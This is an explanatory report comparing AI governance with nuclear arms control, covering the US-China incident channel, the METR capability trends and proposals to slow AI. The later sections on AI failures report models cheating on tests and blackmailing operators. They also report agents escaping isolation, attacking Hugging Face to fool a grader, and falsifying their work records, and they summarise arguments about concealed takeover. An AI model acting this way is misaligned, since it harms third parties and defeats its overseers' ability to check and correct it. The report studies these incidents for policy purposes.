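The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue open to every member state. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel argued that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicize the panel's work. According to Tanner and colleagues, the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. Meanwhile, China is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai,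 and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement.

### The US-China incident channel

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first talks took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). There, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

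Outside experts had been asking for something similar. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) reports a real military scare involving AI. It is unclear how much this scare influenced the agreement, since the two leaders had already decided in May to hold talks.

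Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was nearly identical but used "AI" throughout and put the next exchange "in" November. China also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

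Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report and what a notification would contain. Just over seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

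Bessent expected the November talks in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing AI models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

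It is therefore uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. It did if a conversation between the leaders counts, but no known report describes a separate session of the dialogue or a usable channel. Officials may have met privately, as they did in September, when the Chinese ministry disclosed the talks only afterward.

The statement about military operations would be a restraint if both governments followed it. It extends a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports it only in Bessent's words, and neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. The requirement that humans be involved would also allow a person to approve an AI system's recommendation in a few seconds.

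### Why the channel is harder to build than the hotline

The press has compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, or "red telephone," which is a good precedent in some ways. Both cost little and limit no weapons. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline once the United States separated it from disarmament. Similarly, China accepted the AI channel without any agreement on US chip export restrictions, which the United States had tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

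The hotline was specified in much more detail, though. The two governments settled its equipment and costs in a joint memorandum and opened the line 71 days later. When the AI channel was 71 days old, on 5 December 2026, it rested on one sentence in each government's statement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

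A channel for AI incidents is also harder to make work than the hotline. The hotline needed no list of reportable incidents, because leaders could use it whenever they had something to say. With AI, someone has to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies. That person may work for a private company, which may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one. A warning could also reveal what a model can do or which networks are vulnerable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even that.

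A lack of reports would also be hard to interpret. Operators could tell at once if the hotline had failed, but if China reported no AI incidents for a year, Washington would not know whether there had been none, nobody had noticed them or Beijing had hidden them. The two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging routine reports on small incidents, which would also give their staff practice before a serious one.

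Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, like the hotline, and not arms control. They do not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and nobody verifies or enforces them. As a confidence-building measure, the channel could succeed by preventing one misunderstanding, but the two countries would still have no equivalent of the test ban.

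### The debate over an IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, proposed that an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the most advanced AI projects. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes what such a body could do and where the IAEA model falls short.

The agency's supporters argue that no government will hold back on AI if it suspects that its rival is secretly pressing ahead, and that evidence from international inspectors is more credible than accusations from a competitor. Inspectors could also count physical hardware, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. Under some proposals, inspectors would track these chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil argues that the agency's purpose would be to buy time for research on controlling advanced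 AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, so an agreement could succeed even if it eventually broke down.

The IAEA's work in Iran shows both the value and the limits of inspections. After Iranian dissidents exposed a secret nuclear program, the agency investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its program and accepted extensive inspections. The agency's evidence made it easier for other governments to agree on sanctions. But the agency had not discovered the program on its own, and it could not save the deal when the United States withdrew in 2018.

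Critics argue that an AI agency would be powerless against a major country. The agency that inspects chemical weapons programs can demand entry at 12 hours' notice, compared with the week the IAEA gave before routine inspections in 1961. Yet when Syria broke the chemical weapons treaty, Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stronger penalties. Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities by the time they founded the IAEA.

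Another objection is that an "IAEA for AI" would have to inspect the United States and China. According to the UN panel's report, they have about 75 and 15 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The IAEA never had to police the superpowers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. In this respect, an AI agency would be closer to the plan that failed in 1946 than to the IAEA, founded in 1957. Inspectors can also learn less from chips than from uranium. They can measure a uranium sample's enrichment, but they cannot tell what chips have been computing just by counting them.

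The objections apply more strongly to an agency that would enforce limits than to one with a smaller job, such as agreeing on test methods or passing on warnings of incidents. The IAEA began by inspecting a harmless research reactor in Norway, and its early practice proved useful when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections. But it took 14 years from the agency's founding to establish rules covering all of a country's declared nuclear material, and an AI agency that started small might take about as long.

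### Whether AI governance is ahead of the nuclear schedule

Nuclear governance started quickly. The United Nations had an atomic energy commission within seven months of the first nuclear test, and Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act within 13. The number of AI institutions created in four years is some evidence that governments have moved faster on AI, but the answer depends on which kind of step is compared.

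| Kind of step | Nuclear: years after the first test | AI: years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First UN body | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| First federal law controlling development in the United States | 1.0 | None by 4.0 |
| First tests or inspections by an outside body | About 17 | 1.5 |
| First agreed channel between the main rivals | 17.9 | 3.8 |
| First joint restraint | 13.3 | None by 4.0 |

AI is behind nuclear arms control on the first two rows. The UN commission of 1946 was also more ambitious than today's panel, because it debated an American offer to give up the bomb. Nobody has made a comparable offer on AI. Congress has left frontier AI mostly to voluntary agreements and the states. California, for example, passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

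AI is well ahead in outside testing and in communication between rivals, compared with nuclear arms control at the same stage. The lead in testing is real, but it exists partly because the British institute tests models that companies choose to share, while the IAEA needed a legal right to enter plants in other countries. The lead in communication will matter little until the channel between rivals works.

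The last row matters most for the argument that societies learn to manage dangerous technologies in time, and it has no entry for AI yet. The strongest constraint between the United States and China is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Those limits are closer to the secrecy rules of 1946 than to arms control, because one country imposed them on the other to stay ahead.

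The history of the early nuclear institutions is also a reason not to extrapolate from a fast start. By July 1949, four years after the first nuclear test, the UN talks had been deadlocked for more than a year, and the first joint restraint was still nine years away. The equivalent date for AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT, is December 2026. AI governance has already had reversals, as the United States has revoked a reporting rule and Europe has postponed regulatory obligations.

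To match the nuclear schedule, the United States and China would need to agree on a first joint restraint by early 2036 and put one in a treaty by the end of 2040. Whether either date would be soon enough depends on how much AI changes before then.

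## Whether institutions can keep pace with AI capabilities

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed China's first nuclear test by 44 months. Whether institutions can take as long with AI depends partly on how much the models change in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the length of the tasks leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

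### What a time horizon measures

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by the professionals who completed it successfully. METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks in November 2026.

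A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. It does not mean that a model can do three days of any professional's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs require background knowledge and dealing with other people.

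Estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But some doublings represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so AI needed little improvement to progress through that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling.

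Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own work. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and critics have replied that Anthropic may be well ahead and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.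 If Naam is right about the growth rate, though, institutions have more time than METR's trend implies.

### Nuclear delays in doublings

Dividing a response lag by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings that would occur during the lag. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate from March 2025, to show how much the result depends on the rate.

| Nuclear step | Response lag | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
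|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 44 months | 12.2 | About 4,800 times | 78 times |
| Test moratorium | 56 months | 15.6 | About 48,000 times | 256 times |

Over eight months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 126 hours, or three working weeks. Over 44 months, it would grow to about 129,000 hours, more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has tasks that long to test, so the second figure extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Small errors also compound, so changing the doubling time by 10 percent either way gives growth of about 4 to 5.5 times over eight months, but 2,200 to 12,000 times over 44 months.

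All this assumes the trend holds. Task length is also not a direct measure of danger. A model that can do four weeks of programming is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can do two, and a single new skill, such as designing a pathogen, could matter more than several doublings of task length.

Nuclear weapons also became much more powerful before any treaty restrained them. Yields rose about a thousandfold in the eight and a half years between the Hiroshima bomb and the Bravo test. They doubled about every ten months, roughly a third of the speed of METR's trend. But this growth had ended by the time of the main agreements, because larger bombs had little military use. Between 1962 and 1963 the American stockpile grew by only about 10 percent. Diplomats had worked out the hotline and the partial test ban years before the Cuban crisis, and both still suited the weapons of 1963.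 An AI agreement drafted before a crisis might no longer suit the models in use eight months after the crisis. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point at which further gains stop mattering.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought estimate that the research effort AI can contribute is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has. They think this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

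They worry that human institutions would not speed up to match. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. If technology sped up tenfold and diplomacy did not, the 44-month lag before the Non-Proliferation Treaty would contain almost 37 years of technical change, as much as from Hiroshima to the early 1980s.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar complaint about legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

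The acceleration measured so far is much smaller than tenfold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study of AI research at Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. The research group Epoch AI has also measured an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not be general.

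These findings support the first step of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, that AI can speed up AI research. They provide little evidence about medicine or manufacturing, where progress depends on running trials and building factories, which take time however fast the researchers think.

### Capability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI's effects will keep up with its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use them. Hospitals, for instance, are slow to trust software with decisions that could kill a patient. Organizations also have to rearrange their work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to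 transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

Nuclear weapons also took years to deploy in large numbers, but one determined government was enough to adopt them.

The slow-adoption argument is therefore strongest for jobs and productivity, and weaker for dangers that need only a few users. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do. They can, but the hospital still has to install the fixes, so slow adoption may favor the attacker.

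AI companies adopt their own products quickly. Amodei writes that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Labor market regulators may have decades to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but anyone trying to govern automated AI research probably has much less time.

### Could AI speed up the institutions?

Governments could also use AI themselves. During the Cuban crisis, a model could have translated Khrushchev's letters in seconds. Models could search satellite photographs for hidden sites, or draft treaty language and test it against each side's stated positions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to start using such help before events move too fast.

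Little of the nuclear delay came from slow technical work or drafting. The Conference of Experts designed a monitoring network in seven weeks, and negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. Faster analysis would not have settled the dispute over inspections during the five years in between. Amodei concedes that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments should not use their grave powers hastily.

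Verification is a more promising use of AI. Limits on missiles had to wait about 16 years for satellites that could check compliance, so a new way to check it can remove an obstacle to agreement. AI might help engineers find ways to tell what a data center's chips are computing without revealing a company's secrets. Each government would still have to trust the tool, and might not if its rival had built it. Deciding whether an ambiguous finding is a violation also takes judgment, and METR found models weakest at that kind of work.

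### Proposals to buy time

Some people who build AI want the option of slowing it down. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time." Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and there is not yet a way to slow everyone at once. The signatories ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop one. Because they do not ask anyone to slow down now, the letter is more like the 1958 Conference of Experts than the testing moratorium that followed.

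*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September, calling for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology's benefits are too great to forgo.

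The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

At METR's rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of a doubling, and 14 days is about an eighth. The wait would recur, so its effects would add up. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and the longer wait held up all its work, each cycle would take eight or nine months. If progress slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise to about five months, and horizons would grow roughly 300- to 600-fold over 44 months instead of 4,800-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. Two or three months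 is enough time to test a model, but it is shorter than the eight months taken to reach the fastest nuclear agreement after a crisis.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by backing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Karpf (2026) had already raised a related objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He favors regulation and agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

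A slowdown can favor the leader, as the American freeze proposal of 1964 would have. But a wait that applied only to the strongest models would restrain the leading companies first and might let others catch up. Accusations of regulatory capture would be harder to rebut if the companies decided which models counted as "much stronger" and when the wait was over.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, want a complete halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would last until developers could safely build AI smarter than humans, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which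 the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility; 16 such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would need wide membership to provide that much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

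A fixed limit on computing also weakens over time, because better training methods produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a model that takes ten times as many operations to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods too, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "pause button," with a limit that experts revise regularly. It cites the EU, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without Parliament's full approval.

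Neither proposal could take effect quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tools, particularly limits built into chips, are not ready. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for a treaty, and that delay would make a treaty harder to enforce as chips spread and methods improve. The treaty would also go well beyond what the nuclear powers accepted, since they kept improving their weapons under both the test ban and SALT I.

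Scher and colleagues have nevertheless published a full draft treaty so that governments can act quickly if they change their minds. The hotline is a good precedent for this. But its design did not depend on how powerful the weapons were, whereas the draft AI treaty contains limits that experts would have to keep revising until governments adopted it.

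## Whether AI failures would teach what nuclear crises taught

Governments might not learn from an AI crisis even if they had plenty of time afterward. A failure improves how people manage a technology only if they survive it, notice it and trace it to its cause. The failure also has to alarm someone with the power to act, and the parties have to be able to agree on a remedy. Nuclear fallout and the Cuban missile crisis both roughly met these conditions.

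| Condition | Fallout | Cuban missile crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable | For most people, though not for everyone exposed | Yes, because no war broke out |
| Noticed | Citizens could measure it in milk and teeth | Both leaders lived through it |
| Traced to its cause | Strontium-90 levels rose with the tests | Slow messages were an obvious fault, though the deeper causes were in dispute |
| Alarming to people who could act | Voters, after several years | Both leaders, at once |
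| Matched by an agreed remedy | A ban on tests in the open air | The hotline |

The superpowers never fought the nuclear war that people feared most, so their leaders had to judge what one would be like from Hiroshima, weapons tests and close calls. This was reasonable, because a bomb works the same way in a test as in a war. It is less clear that the failures of a weak AI show how a much stronger one would fail.

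### The argument that there is only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the first failure to control an AI much smarter than people may be the last. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity, and they may succeed.
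2. A superintelligence could kill everyone, or prevent anyone from correcting it, if its goals gave it a reason to. Nobody would be left to learn from the failure.
3. Developers train AI models instead of designing them part by part. They cannot read a model's goals directly and have to judge it by its behavior.
4. They can safely test that behavior only in a model too weak to take over. Such a model may behave well because it has no chance of winning, and that reason disappears once it is strong enough.
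5. Safety methods developed on weak models therefore have to work on a superintelligence at the first attempt. Engineers often fail at this even with technology they understand well.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem in step 4 to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by giving him pretend powers over a town. He might behave well only because the townspeople could still stop him.

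For step 5, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses examples from space flight. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The error left engineers unable to send a fix, and an AI that resisted correction would likewise prevent people from fixing its faults. In 1993, NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was a fuel leak that built up over 11 months in space, under conditions that engineers could not fully reproduce on Earth.

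A review on the legal site Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters most for whether people would learn from AI failures.

### Gradual arrival and visible failures

The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot by trial and error.

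Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to the first moment, if any, when AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes several ways they might gain that power. In one, a single AI could take over without help from others. If a takeover needed many AI systems to cooperate, some attempts might fail in public before one succeeded.

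*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that even gradual progress leads from conditions where people can observe failures to conditions where a failure kills them, and that developers have to generalize from the first to the second. *Irretrievability* compares this with the German invasion of France in 1940. The French command expected any advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. German units crossed one after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France could not rebuild its defenses between the first unit and the last. The French command had also drawn its confident and mistaken expectations from an earlier war.

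Some alignment researchers make a stronger objection, that weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones do. To hide its intentions until it could take over, a model would have to deceive people without ever slipping, while still making mistakes at everything else. A model that expected a stronger one to replace it might also attempt a takeover despite a poor chance of success, and the attempt would serve as a warning.

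Yudkowsky and Soares agree that visible failures happen but doubt that people will respond well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they list models that have cheated on tests and tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory settings. They say the public reacted with little concern. Companies usually retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, which may hide the cause without removing it.

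The objections suggest that developers will get many chances to learn from failures before any decisive one. But they do not show that the lessons will carry over, and nobody can test that in advance. The lessons are more likely to carry over if developers find out why a model misbehaved than if they only train it to stop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test so far of how people learn from an AI failure began in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack themselves.

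OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Some recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined anyway.

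The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers. Many had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They kept going because they believed the grader would check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

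The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. About 7 percent of the records the investigators checked contained small falsified passages.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

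The report explains what the agents were trying to do, but not what in their training made them willing to do it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find out. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data and see whether the behavior changed.

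By comparison, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to show what AI companies cannot yet do. The METR investigation established a motive within weeks, which is more than they might have expected, but it did not find an underlying fault comparable to the damaged wiring.

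### What followed

The clearest effects were in American politics. By 23 July, 12 days after the attack began, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*).

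Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

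The break-in's influence on the main Senate safety bill is less clear. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) cited both the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as reasons for binding standards.

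In early September, Gold expected the bill within days (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026), but the timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted it.

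OpenAI became more open under pressure. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Fortune, 2026), which it published in August. In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc, 2026). The break-in probably contributed to that request, although a company under Senate investigation has other reasons to support new rules.

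The evidence that the attack affected diplomacy is the weakest. The US-China incident channel came 11 weeks after the attack began, but the two governments had planned their talks before the attack. The White House accord followed four days after the channel, and its timing is also weak evidence that the attack led to it.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. It is too early to call this a failure, because less than five months had gone by and the hotline took eight months. The break-in was survivable, people noticed it, and it alarmed some who could act. But the investigators traced only part of the cause, and lawmakers had not agreed on a remedy.

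### How a crisis could unlock cooperation

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and private companies have most of the money and expertise. A crisis could briefly make doing nothing a worse option than cooperating.

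The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is one of three earlier crises examined. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and set stricter rules on bank capital, though poorer countries had little say.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The COVID-19 pandemic did far more harm but produced almost no lasting international system for handling similar threats.

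Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to help if the problem is undeniable, hurts all the major powers about equally, and falls in a field that already has trusted experts and working institutions. The Hugging Face break-in happened after they published in March 2026, so it is a small test of their argument. It harmed one company rather than all the major powers equally, and like WannaCry it led mainly to domestic action.

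Most of their advice is about what to prepare beforehand:

- Governments should draft agreements in advance, with the main obligations settled and other parts that they can adapt to the crisis. The United States had a draft on refrigerant gases ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.
- They should agree on "red lines", or unacceptable risks, and on what happens if someone crosses one.
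- AI safety institutes should have a formal role in a crisis and the money to perform it. Governments also need emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits.
- Developers should build ways to shut models down quickly and share information about failures with governments.
- Diplomats and technical experts need private channels to their foreign counterparts, and officials should practice explaining a crisis without causing panic.

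This fits the nuclear record, in which the hotline and the partial test ban had both been proposed before the Cuban missile crisis. The study is less convincing on how often crises lead to cooperation, because it covers only three in detail. Including the Korean War, which led to no nuclear agreement, would lower the rate. Wilkinson and colleagues also concede that the success of the response to the financial crisis is disputed, though they point to the scale of the reforms.

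### Blame, secrecy and a faster race

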